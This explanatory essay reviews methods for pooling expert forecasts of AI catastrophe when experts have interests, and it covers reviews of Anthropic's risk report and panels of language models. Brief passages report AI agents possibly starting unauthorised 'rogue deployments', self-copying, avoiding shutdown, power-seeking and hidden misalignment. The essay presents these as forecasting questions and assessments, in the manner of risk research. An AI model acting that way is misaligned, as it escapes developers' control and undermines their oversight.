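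The verdict can change when panellists misjudge their colleagues, even if nobody's view of AI changes. Suppose the organiser asks the invented six-person panel whether the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, and four of the six (67%) say yes. If the safety researchers predict that 90% will say yes, the engineers 67% and the generalists 60%, the average prediction is 72%. That is higher than the actual 67%, so "no" wins. If the generalists predict 30% instead, the average falls to 62% and "yes" wins. In the XPT, the most worried participants overestimated how worried others were. Whatever its cause, that error would push the rule towards the lower answer.

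*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) points out that, if respondents understand the model, organisers could ask them what share of people would give each answer in each state of the world. For AI, organisers would ask what share of safety researchers would say the danger is real if it were, and what share would say so if it were not. The answers would supply the likelihood ratio an organiser needs to discount an interested party's opinion. But respondents would probably disagree about these shares as much as they disagree about the danger.

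### Tests of the truth serum

In most experiments on the truth serum, the experimenters told respondents that honest answers would earn the most but didn't explain why, so the experiments didn't test the formula itself. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". It reduces exaggeration. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to donate gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. Hypothetical respondents who had been told that the scoring rewarded honesty said 47%. In an experiment by Barrage and Lee, 40% voted for a donation when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical, and the same promise lowered the hypothetical share only to 66%.

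These respondents were overstating something they could have reported accurately. A similar promise might stop an engineer from adjusting an estimate to please an employer, but it would do little to correct a biased estimate that the engineer sincerely believes. Lehmann also objects that the promise can be false, since honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest and the model's assumptions hold.

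Respondents who understand such payments may exploit them. Gao and colleagues tested a method similar to the truth serum, which pays people according to how their report matches another person's. Online workers played repeatedly and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth. Workers who received a flat fee were more honest. Coordination was unusually easy in this game and honest reporting took no effort, so a panel of professionals answering once might behave better.

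Zhou and colleagues (2019) applied the truth serum to long-term energy prices, asking experts to choose among seven ranges. Experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, got high scores, but those who predicted a rise of 26% to 50% got a negative one. If the scores reflected accuracy, the middle range could not score worse than both its neighbours. This study is the most relevant test for distant events, and it suggests that the model's assumptions did not hold.

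The surprisingly popular rule has a mixed record. Prelec and colleagues found that it gave the right answer more often than majority voting or voting weighted by confidence. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends it to ranking several options. But Lehmann reports that it did not significantly beat majority voting in a study by Wilkening and colleagues, and did little better than simpler methods in three others. In forecasts of American football games, it performed slightly worse than media experts, even when the organisers counted only people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. None of these tests used rare events.

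Prelec's main formula is also a problem for small panels. It suits very large groups, because each person's answer counts towards its own popularity, and in a group of six each answer is a sixth of the total. He also gave a version for three or more people that leaves out the two being compared. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the score to train language models not to flatter users, and keeps the large-group formula with 64 responses at a time. This is a new use of the truth serum, but it doesn't test how well the method works on forecasts.

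A later variant, "choice-matching", links an unanswerable question to one that can be checked. In Lehmann's illustration, people estimate what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100, then forecast whether a company will reach a particular fusion milestone by 2030. They are paid partly for the accuracy of their own 2030 forecast and partly for the accuracy of the 2030 forecasts of people who gave the same answer about 2100. A fusion sceptic should therefore give the sceptical answer about 2100, because they expect other sceptics to forecast 2030 most accurately.

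This requires respondents to believe that the two answers are positively related. Zawojska and Krawczyk paired what Warsaw residents would pay for solar panels with how much they would spend on reforestation. Only 54% thought the two were positively related, and 25% thought the relation was negative. A version for AI might pair a question about extinction by 2100 with one about a milestone for AI capabilities in 2030. But an engineer can expect rapid progress and little danger. If worried people forecast capabilities better, that engineer would earn more by claiming to be worried.

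### Correcting for information that everyone shares

The surprisingly popular rule picks an answer from a list. In 2019 Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed "pivoting", a method that produces a number. It addresses a weakness of simple averages, which repeatedly count information that everyone has.

Suppose 40,000 people attended a festival. Everyone has read a newspaper report that put attendance at 20,000, and each person also has a private clue, such as the length of a queue. The private clues are right on average. If people give the report and their own clue equal weight, their estimates average 30,000. Asking a thousand more people averages out the errors in the private clues, but the average estimate stays near 30,000 because the report still has half the weight.

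The organiser therefore also asks each person to predict the average of everybody else's estimates. People know that others have read the newspaper too. They can't see the others' clues, so they use their own best estimate instead, which is 30,000 on average. Their predictions then average 25,000, halfway between that and the newspaper's figure. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, give the simplest version of the formula:

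pooled estimate = 2 × average estimate − average prediction of others

This gives 2 × 30,000 − 25,000 = 35,000, which halves the error. Palley and Soll propose other weights for other assumptions about what information people share.

The formula treats a shared positional offset as shared information, and corrects for it, only if people know that the others have it. If a famous published figure has pulled everyone's estimates of AI danger towards 5%, and everyone knows this, the formula will move the estimate away from 5%. But suppose the true probability is 2% and a reluctance to believe bad news has led everyone to say 1%. Nobody has noticed this, and each person thinks they are just following the evidence, so they expect the others to say about 1% too. The formula then gives 2 × 1% − 1% = 1%, which leaves the bias in place.

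Offsets that differ between groups cause a different problem. The formula changes the pooled estimate only when panel members mispredict one another's answers. If every member of the six-person panel correctly predicted the average of the other five, those predictions would average 6.3%, the same as the panel's own average, and the formula would change nothing. Suppose the safety researchers predict 12% and 8%, when the correct figures are 3.5% and 5.5%, and everyone else predicts correctly. The pooled estimate falls to 4.4%. If instead only the two generalists are wrong, each predicting 1% when the correct figure is about 7.5%, it rises to 8.4%.

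The formula can also give impossible answers for rare events. If panel members say 1% on average and expect the others to say 3%, the pooled estimate is −1%. Applying the formula to log-odds avoids this and gives 0.33%, but the organiser has to defend that choice too.

Palley and Soll tested pivoting in four studies, and Lehmann notes that the gains shrank as the tasks became more realistic. The method improved estimates slightly when participants judged a biased coin from a few tosses, some shared and some private, as the theory assumes. The gain was much smaller when students estimated grocery prices. For college basketball games, the method reduced errors by only about 1%, although those forecasters barely did better than chance.

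Later variants use the predictions to set weights. Palley and Satopää give more weight to people whose predictions, taken together, come close to the whole group's average. On the six-person panel, this would probably favour the engineers, whose own views are near the middle. Martinie and colleagues give more weight to people whose estimates differ most from what they expect others to say, on the theory that they have private information. That would favour the safety researchers and the generalists. Both methods have improved Brier scores on general-knowledge questions, and a variant by Rilling beat its predecessors in 8 of 12 datasets. None of these methods significantly beat the simple mean on the basketball games.

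Wang and colleagues tested pivoting on seven sets of yes-or-no questions from Prelec's 2017 study. Their Brier score runs from 0 (best) to 2, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Pivoting beat the mean on four sets and lost on three. Averaging their results over the seven sets gives 0.423 for pivoting and 0.410 for the mean, so pivoting did slightly worse overall. All of these tests used questions whose answers the experimenters could check, unlike questions about distant disasters.

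### Accuracy inferred from agreement

If people answer many questions, organisers can estimate their accuracy without asking them to predict one another's answers. Suppose each member of a panel answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two members agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. An organiser who sees 58% agreement can work backwards to 70% accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers.

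Surrogate scoring, which *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) introduced, uses this kind of reasoning to estimate each forecaster's score. The organiser makes a stand-in for the unknown outcome by drawing yes or no at random, with the average of the other forecasters' probabilities as the chance of yes. The stand-in is sometimes wrong, so the organiser estimates its error rates from the pattern of forecasts across all the questions and corrects for them. If the stand-in is yes:

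surrogate score = [(1 − e₀) × score if yes − e₁ × score if no] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Here e₀ is the chance that the stand-in is yes when the truth is no, and e₁ is the chance that it is no when the truth is yes. If the stand-in is no, e₀ and e₁ swap places in the formula, as do the two scores. A forecaster who says 20% would have an ordinary squared error of 0.04 if the event didn't happen and 0.64 if it did. With e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, the surrogate score is 0.94 when the stand-in is yes and −0.06 when it is no. If the event doesn't happen, the stand-in is no 90% of the time, and the average is 0.9 × (−0.06) + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.04. If it does happen, the average is 0.3 × (−0.06) + 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.64. Over many questions, the forecaster's average score is therefore about what the real outcomes would have given.

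Wang and colleagues compared five scores of this type on 14 sets of questions, including seven from American forecasting tournaments. They ranked the forecasters, kept the top tenth (or the top ten people, if that was more) and averaged their forecasts. This gave Brier scores of 0.221 to 0.230 across the 14 sets, compared with 0.290 for the mean of all forecasters. About 60% of the people whom all five scores placed in the top 30% actually belonged there.

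Selecting forecasters helps less when compared with a stronger way of averaging. On the seven tournament sets, averaging everyone's log-odds and doubling the result gives a mean score of 0.108, while the averages of the selected forecasters range from 0.115 to 0.123. Selecting forecasters first and then doubling their average log-odds gives 0.101 to 0.112, so selection adds little there. On one of the sets from Prelec's study, where the majority was right on only 62% of the questions, the selected forecasters' averages scored between 0.52 and 0.54, worse than the mean of the whole group (0.47) and worse than answering 50% every time.

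All five scores assume that forecasters' errors are unrelated once the truth is known, and colleagues at one employer violate this assumption. Suppose two engineers are each right 70% of the time but read the same internal reports and make many of the same mistakes, so that they agree on 82% of questions. An organiser who inferred their accuracy from their agreement would conclude that they are right 90% of the time. Shared bias is therefore counted as skill, and the largest group on the panel benefits most because its members have the most people to agree with. Wang and colleagues warn against using the scores when forecasters talk to one another first, or when they are AI systems trained on similar data. Safety researchers who attend the same meetings would have the same problem.

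The scores also assume that all the questions are of a similar kind, which is needed to learn the error rates. A question about extinction is unlike any other that could be put in the same set. Rare events cause trouble even when there are many questions about them. Two people who answer no to 100 questions about coups agree every time, whether or not they know anything about coups. Some of the scores subtract the agreement expected by chance, so these two people correctly score zero. But those scores then reward only agreement on the cases where a yes is likely, and there may be too few of these to tell skill from luck.

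Lehmann describes a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues of forecasts of low-probability events. Scoring people against the group's pooled estimate made them more accurate than giving them no incentive, and about as accurate as Brier scores did. This suggests that such scoring can motivate effort. It doesn't show that the pooled estimate is unbiased, and the study used events for which researchers could measure accuracy.

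In earlier work, Atanasov and colleagues proposed "full accuracy scoring", which grades forecasts against real outcomes when they are known and against the pooled estimate otherwise. In two past tournaments, this identified the best forecasters earlier than track records alone did, though the benefit faded as more questions resolved. In one of them, the comparison with the pooled estimate had barely any predictive value by itself. The study gives no reason for this. An AI panel could start this way and replace the pooled estimates with outcomes as they arrive, although the estimate for extinction would never be replaced.

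### Markets that pay out at their own closing price

Prediction markets normally pay traders when the event happens or fails to happen. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays according to the last forecast instead. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. An organiser who wants 40 scored forecasters on average, and a flat fee for the last 10, would set that probability at 1 in 50. Everybody before the last 10 is paid for moving the forecast towards the final one:

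payment = r × ln(q ÷ q′) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − q′))

Here q is the person's forecast, q′ is the one just before it and r is the final one. Someone who raises the forecast from 5% to 8% earns 0.018 units if the market closes at 10%, and loses 0.012 if it closes at 4%. If everybody repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything.

A forecaster could try to mislead later forecasters, since their forecasts decide the payment. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this isn't worthwhile if enough people with independent information follow, because their evidence outweighs the false signal. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so the last forecast is the best available substitute for the truth. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, provided that everyone starts with the same prior beliefs, reasons perfectly and has information that is independent once the truth is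 known.

Those conditions exclude most of what makes AI danger controversial. The XPT's participants hardly changed one another's minds in four months, so we can't expect a generalist at the end of the queue to absorb the forecasts of twenty safety researchers. The closing forecast may be whatever the last person already believed, such as 20% or 0.2%, and others would try to guess who the last person will be. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the last trader "extremely powerful", and also raises the concern that the design needs traders who don't care about the outcome and forecasts that don't affect the outcome. An engineer with shares in an AI company may care a lot whether a published market puts the danger at 1% or 10%, and a high figure might lead governments to act, which would reduce the danger.

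Srinivasan and colleagues call testing their design the most important next step and caution that the probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit. Existing experiments used simpler markets. Ahlstrom-Vij had online participants use play-money markets to estimate the share of black balls in an urn from a few draws. Markets that paid out at a closing price were as accurate as ordinary ones, but many participants failed the comprehension check, so they may not have noticed the difference. Slamka and colleagues, with 78 participants, found three such designs slightly less accurate than an ordinary market, and all three did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Neither experiment involved a rare or distant event, or traders with a stake in the answer.

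Two proposals try to repair the design. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) would give scientists equal amounts of play money and a chat channel, then pick the winning side by a random draw, using the final price as the probability. It argues that participants would share their evidence openly, but it doesn't test this with an experiment. *Evidence Markets* (2026) would settle a question on evidence that traders submit instead of on the last reported belief. That would suit AI danger better, because people can check an incident report but not a belief. Somebody would still have to decide how much each piece of evidence matters, which is what the panel disagrees about.

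### LEAP's question about its own panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, has used a simpler version of the idea. One question in its first survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Respondents then estimated what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute can score these forecasts against the panel's later choices, so nobody has to define rapid progress precisely.

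The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid". When the results came out in November 2025, both Murphy and colleagues and the institute's announcement presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning.

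Bouchard also imagined asking volcanologists what share of their profession will say, in 2050, that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The share will almost certainly be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely might answer 100%, while someone who thinks it 49% likely might answer 0%.

This is right if people give the most likely share. But LEAP scored the answers by squared error, and under that rule the best answer is the average share a person expects. If there is a 51% chance that everybody says yes and a 49% chance that nobody does, the best answer is 51%, the same as the probability of a yes. One of the report's authors defended the question along these lines, citing research on using a crowd's judgment to settle questions. The defence works only if respondents understand the scoring and the 2030 panel will be unanimous. The table shows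 how far the implied probability of rapid progress moves if the panel is not unanimous.

| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel choosing "rapid" if it is not | Probability implied by an average of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |

The panelists probably won't be unanimous about 2030, because they already disagree so much about the present. The same author mentioned that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, while Bouchard thought it described something close to human-level AI.

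A second critic took up the argument with the institute, which had changed the report by 2 December 2025. The report now gives the result as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The institute corrected its online announcement too. Bouchard also complained that the results left out the words "best matching", which the author agreed to restore, and that the survey offered nothing slower than the slow scenario, which may have pulled answers upwards. The author defended the design, replying that "best matching" already covered slower progress.

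The correction made the report accurate but didn't recover the probability readers wanted. An organiser could get that probability by asking for it directly and adding the question about the panel only to score people, much as the institute did in the XPT.

An organiser could also ask forecasters to predict the probability of extinction that the panel's median member will give in 2035. Unlike extinction, this can be checked, and good forecasters would have a reason to consider what evidence the next decade might bring. But if the 2035 panel has the same offset as today's, the most accurate forecasters will be those who include that offset in their predictions. The organiser could also change the answer by recruiting different people before then.

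## Procedures that deal with interests without weights

An organiser can also leave every estimate and weight alone and change who argues, who judges or what officials see. These procedures don't require scoring forecasters, so organisers can use them on questions that can't be resolved. But it is just as hard to show that they bring anyone closer to the truth.

### Opponents looking for shared tests

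After neither side persuaded the other in the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The project brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the probability above 10%.

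Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

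The least worried member of the concerned group still ended with a higher estimate than the most worried sceptic. In log-odds, the gap between the medians shrank by about 8%, from 5.8 to 5.3. The discussions may not have caused even this small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the way policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, just after the release of GPT-4.

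Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The organisers held about 35 moderated video calls in which participants had to summarise each other's views, and at the end each side could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

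The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had a reading list and question sessions with people worried about AI. The project's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended some of the reading and some of the concerned participants. If this arrangement favoured either side, it was probably the concerned one, which makes the sceptics' refusal to change their views more striking.

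The main product was a ranking of near-term questions, or "cruxes". The organisers and participants proposed about 250, and the participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising. Four of these then got about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their probability of catastrophe if it was. Their probability if the answer was no follows from a simple rule:

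current estimate = P(yes) × estimate if yes + P(no) × estimate if no

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening, and would drop to 6.2% if it did. That person must rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. A question's value is how far its answer would move the person on average, compared with how far they would move if an oracle revealed whether the catastrophe would happen. Measured by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, this question is worth about 5% as much as the oracle's answer. At least half the participants in each group had a question of roughly that value or better. Sceptics had little room to move, because someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%.

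One of the strongest questions for both groups was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned group's other top questions were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress ranked low, although they dominate public argument.

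If each sceptic is paired with each concerned participant, the METR question would narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Small reductions are expected mathematically, because a person's current estimate must equal the average they expect it to have after the answer. If two people agree on how likely a yes is, and neither answer would change which of them has the higher estimate, their expected gap after the answer equals their gap today. A question narrows the gap on average only when the two disagree about how likely a yes is, and the sceptics and concerned participants disagree mostly about what a given answer would mean.

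Most of the questions will not resolve until 2030. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, comes closest to an early answer on METR's question. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-made summary, METR found that agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without their developers' permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. This is partway to the event in the question but doesn't settle it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that meeting one of the question's criteria would take a team of human engineers. Peers' forecasts have also changed, at least on a related subject, as LEAP's superforecasters now expect AI to have more impact than they did in 2025.

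The groups were much closer about the distant future. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group's odds were 1.6 times the sceptics' on this broader question, compared with about 200 times for catastrophe by 2100. Both groups thought that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

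An organiser who treated the whole gap between the two sides' estimates for 2100 as bias from the respondents' positions would be correcting a disagreement that is largely about timing. Motives could still explain why the two sides expect events at such different times. A commenter on the institute's summary argued that superforecasters lose little by raising an estimate to 2%, whereas safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history. Another thought that the concerned side relies on long arguments because it predicts a break with the past and has to explain why. The project wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

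More informative questions might help. In a related project, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them AI and existential risk experts, to find some. For eight superforecasters, the resulting questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

### Advocates and evaluators

Participants in the adversarial collaboration argued for a position and then judged the arguments, including their own. American nuclear regulators have a procedure that assigns arguing and judging to different people.

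The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) procedure grew out of a dispute in the 1980s over how strongly earthquakes might shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied this for the regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute did so for the power companies. Both used panels of experts, but Livermore's average estimates were much higher. The regulator, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute then sponsored the committee to find out why. It reported in 1997 that the gap came mostly from procedure rather than from different facts. One of Livermore's ground-motion experts had used a model that predicted far stronger shaking than the others' models, and its predictions dominated the average.

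The committee responded by defining roles. "Proponents" argue for a particular model, and "resource experts" present data. "Evaluators" question both and decide how much credence each model deserves. They should represent the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold, rather than press their own. A separate panel reviews the study from the start, so that it can object before the results are final. One person may be both proponent and evaluator, but has to make clear which role they are playing.

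These roles make a person's attachment to a model public, but they don't by themselves reveal who pays that person. A panel on AI danger would also need its members to declare salaries, shares and grants, and would probably have to bar anyone with large holdings in AI companies from serving as an evaluator. A safety researcher and an engineer whose estimates are 20% and 2% could still appear as proponents, where their interests would do less harm because everyone would expect them to argue a case.

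There is little evidence that separating the roles changes results. The Livermore dispute shows that procedure can matter a great deal, because when Livermore went back to its experts in the early 1990s, its estimates fell much closer to the industry's. But the committee wrote down the separated roles only later, so the dispute doesn't test them. Nobody seems to have run the same hazard study both with and without separated roles. Comparing estimates with actual earthquakes can't settle the question either, because regulators care about shaking so strong that a site might experience it once in 10,000 years.

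The roles also don't stop interested parties from contesting the result. A large Swiss study, PEGASOS, used the most demanding version of the procedure and produced higher estimates than earlier work. In 2005 Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the Swiss plants, published a paper arguing that the method had overstated the hazard, and members of the original committee published a rebuttal. The plants' operators later paid for a refined study. Klügel's employer had an obvious interest in a lower figure, but that doesn't make his criticism wrong.

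Evaluators of earthquake models can at least draw on records of thousands of smaller earthquakes, but evaluators of AI danger would have to judge arguments about systems that nobody has built. Their fields would influence which arguments they found plausible, so the organiser's choice of evaluators would shape the result, much as the choice of panel members does in reciprocal scoring.

### Leaving the estimates separate

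SSHAC's procedure still ends with a single combined distribution. David Keith, a physicist who works on climate and energy policy, questioned that step in a 1996 essay on when to combine expert judgments. He argued that the share of experts who hold a view does not measure the probability that the view is right. If two-thirds of a panel believe one climate model and a third believe another, averaging their judgments treats the number of experts behind each model as evidence for it.

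In a study published the year before, Keith and Granger Morgan, an engineer who studies public policy, interviewed 16 American climate scientists and presented each scientist's probabilities side by side. One expected far less warming than the others and was very sure of it. Averaging all 16 would have hidden that disagreement in a slightly wider range. In a 2014 article on the use and abuse of expert elicitation, Morgan advised analysts whose experts have different models of the world to run the analysis separately for each expert, and to see whether the disagreement affects the decision before choosing whether to combine the experts' judgments.

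This advice suits AI danger because the two sides of the adversarial collaboration disagreed about how the world works. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals once humans arrived. Averaging the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% gives about 10%, which follows from neither view.

The invented six-person panel shows when a government that has to act needs a single probability. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the danger and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $1 trillion. The measure is then worth its cost to anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe above that cost divided by $100 billion.

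| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile above | Panel members in favour | Mean (6.3%) | Median (3.5%) | Average log-odds (2.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1% | 6 of 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion | 1% | 4 of 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $4 billion | 4% | 3 of 6 | Yes | No | No |
| $15 billion | 15% | 1 of 6 | No | No | No |

At $100 million, the official doesn't need a pooled estimate, because even the generalist, who estimates the risk at 0.2%, would pay. One of the real sceptics similarly wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. At $4 billion, the panel splits evenly and the decision depends on the pooling formula.

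Refusing to pool the estimates doesn't help the official in that case. An official who rejects the measure is acting as though the probability were below 4%, and one who accepts it as though it were higher. Either way, the official has implicitly weighted the panel, and their own interests may have influenced the weights. A published formula would at least let others see the weights. Reporting groups separately therefore works best as a first step. It shows which decisions would be the same under every group's estimates, and whose estimates the other decisions depend on.

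### Outside review of a company's estimate

An official may have only one estimate of an AI system's danger, from the company that built it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Its argument had eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from narrower misalignment. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low.

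Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

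The reason matters because capabilities are growing quickly. In an invented example, a company and a reviewer both multiply three probabilities.

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model could cause a catastrophe | 50% | 2% |
| It would try to, if it could | 2% | 30% |
| Nobody would stop it | 10% | 50% |
| Risk today | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Risk once a model certainly could | 0.2% | 15% |

The company and the reviewer would both call today's risk low, but the reviewer's estimate for a model that certainly could cause a catastrophe is 75 times the company's. A panel that collected only the final figures would record that the two nearly agree.

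The reviewers also worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, an error in the direction you would expect from the company's interest. However, Anthropic says it withholds some information to avoid helping rivals or attackers, so the omission needn't have been a deliberate attempt to reassure.

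Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it removed nothing, and they made only small changes of wording and method after its comments. Two weeks later, Anthropic used such rights much more heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk and a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore judge how much is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

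METR's word is stronger evidence if METR would have objected to a bad argument, and it has objected before. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

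Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of them. Amodei has promised evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

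That criticism is stronger on the question of authority than on the direction of the bias. Friendships with company staff may make a reviewer gentler, but METR exists because people think AI may be dangerous, and its reputation would suffer badly if it dismissed a danger that turned out to be real. A second reviewer with different ties, such as a government institute or a sceptical academic group, would help show how much the verdict depends on who gives it.

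### Panels of language models

Anthropic's August report also includes a section where Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Organisers have begun to use language models as panel members because the models are cheap, answer within minutes and hold no shares.

In *Scalable Delphi*, five copies of a model each play an expert with a different background. They give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary written by another copy, and revise. The method did well on questions with known answers, where the models estimated how often a particular AI agent succeeds on a set of hacking tasks, given other agents' results. The two strongest models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on three sets of tasks, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. The panel members were less good at judging their own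 uncertainty, and their ranges contained the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks.

The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies, two on cyberattacks and one on melting ice sheets. They differed most on forecasts for the distant future and on open-ended counts. One gap on ransomware came from an ambiguous question, and the panel's answers became consistent once the researchers reworded it. Being able to reword a question and ask it again is an advantage over human panels, which are hard to reconvene.

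Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared simulated experts with nine human cybersecurity experts. Their estimates were close for probabilities, such as the chance that a step in an attack succeeds. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often expected AI to make much less difference than the humans did. They also estimated a lower total risk, and the gap widened as the AI system under discussion became more capable. The simulated experts were more certain of their estimates. The two papers share an author, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

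In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its test of short-term forecasting. The comparison relies on superforecasts from 2024, which the institute had to extrapolate. Several of the best entries came from xAI and Google DeepMind, which sell AI. Accuracy over months doesn't show that AI systems, or human forecasters, would be accurate about extinction.

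The company that trains each of these models decides how it talks about AI and its dangers. Estimates that are too low would suit that company, and the simulated cybersecurity experts did give low estimates. The cause could be commercial bias, but it could equally be caution about large numbers, or the human experts' estimates could have been too high. Giving one model five invented careers doesn't reduce a bias from its training. Mixing models from several companies would reduce the effect of each model's quirks, but not of an interest that all AI companies share. Models also learn from what people have written, so their agreement with a human panel may only mean that they have learned the panel's offset.

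Hiding company names to reduce bias could also make estimates less accurate. When *Scalable Delphi* withheld the names of the AI agents and the tests, the correlation between estimates and true success rates on one set of tasks fell from 0.97 to −0.22, because the names carried most of the useful information. Swapping names is more promising. An organiser could give a model the same safety report several times, changing only the company named as its author, much as the courtroom experiment kept the case files and changed the client. That would measure a model's favouritism towards its maker, which is almost impossible to measure in a human employee. It would miss a bias in favour of AI companies in general, because every version would still name an AI company as the author.
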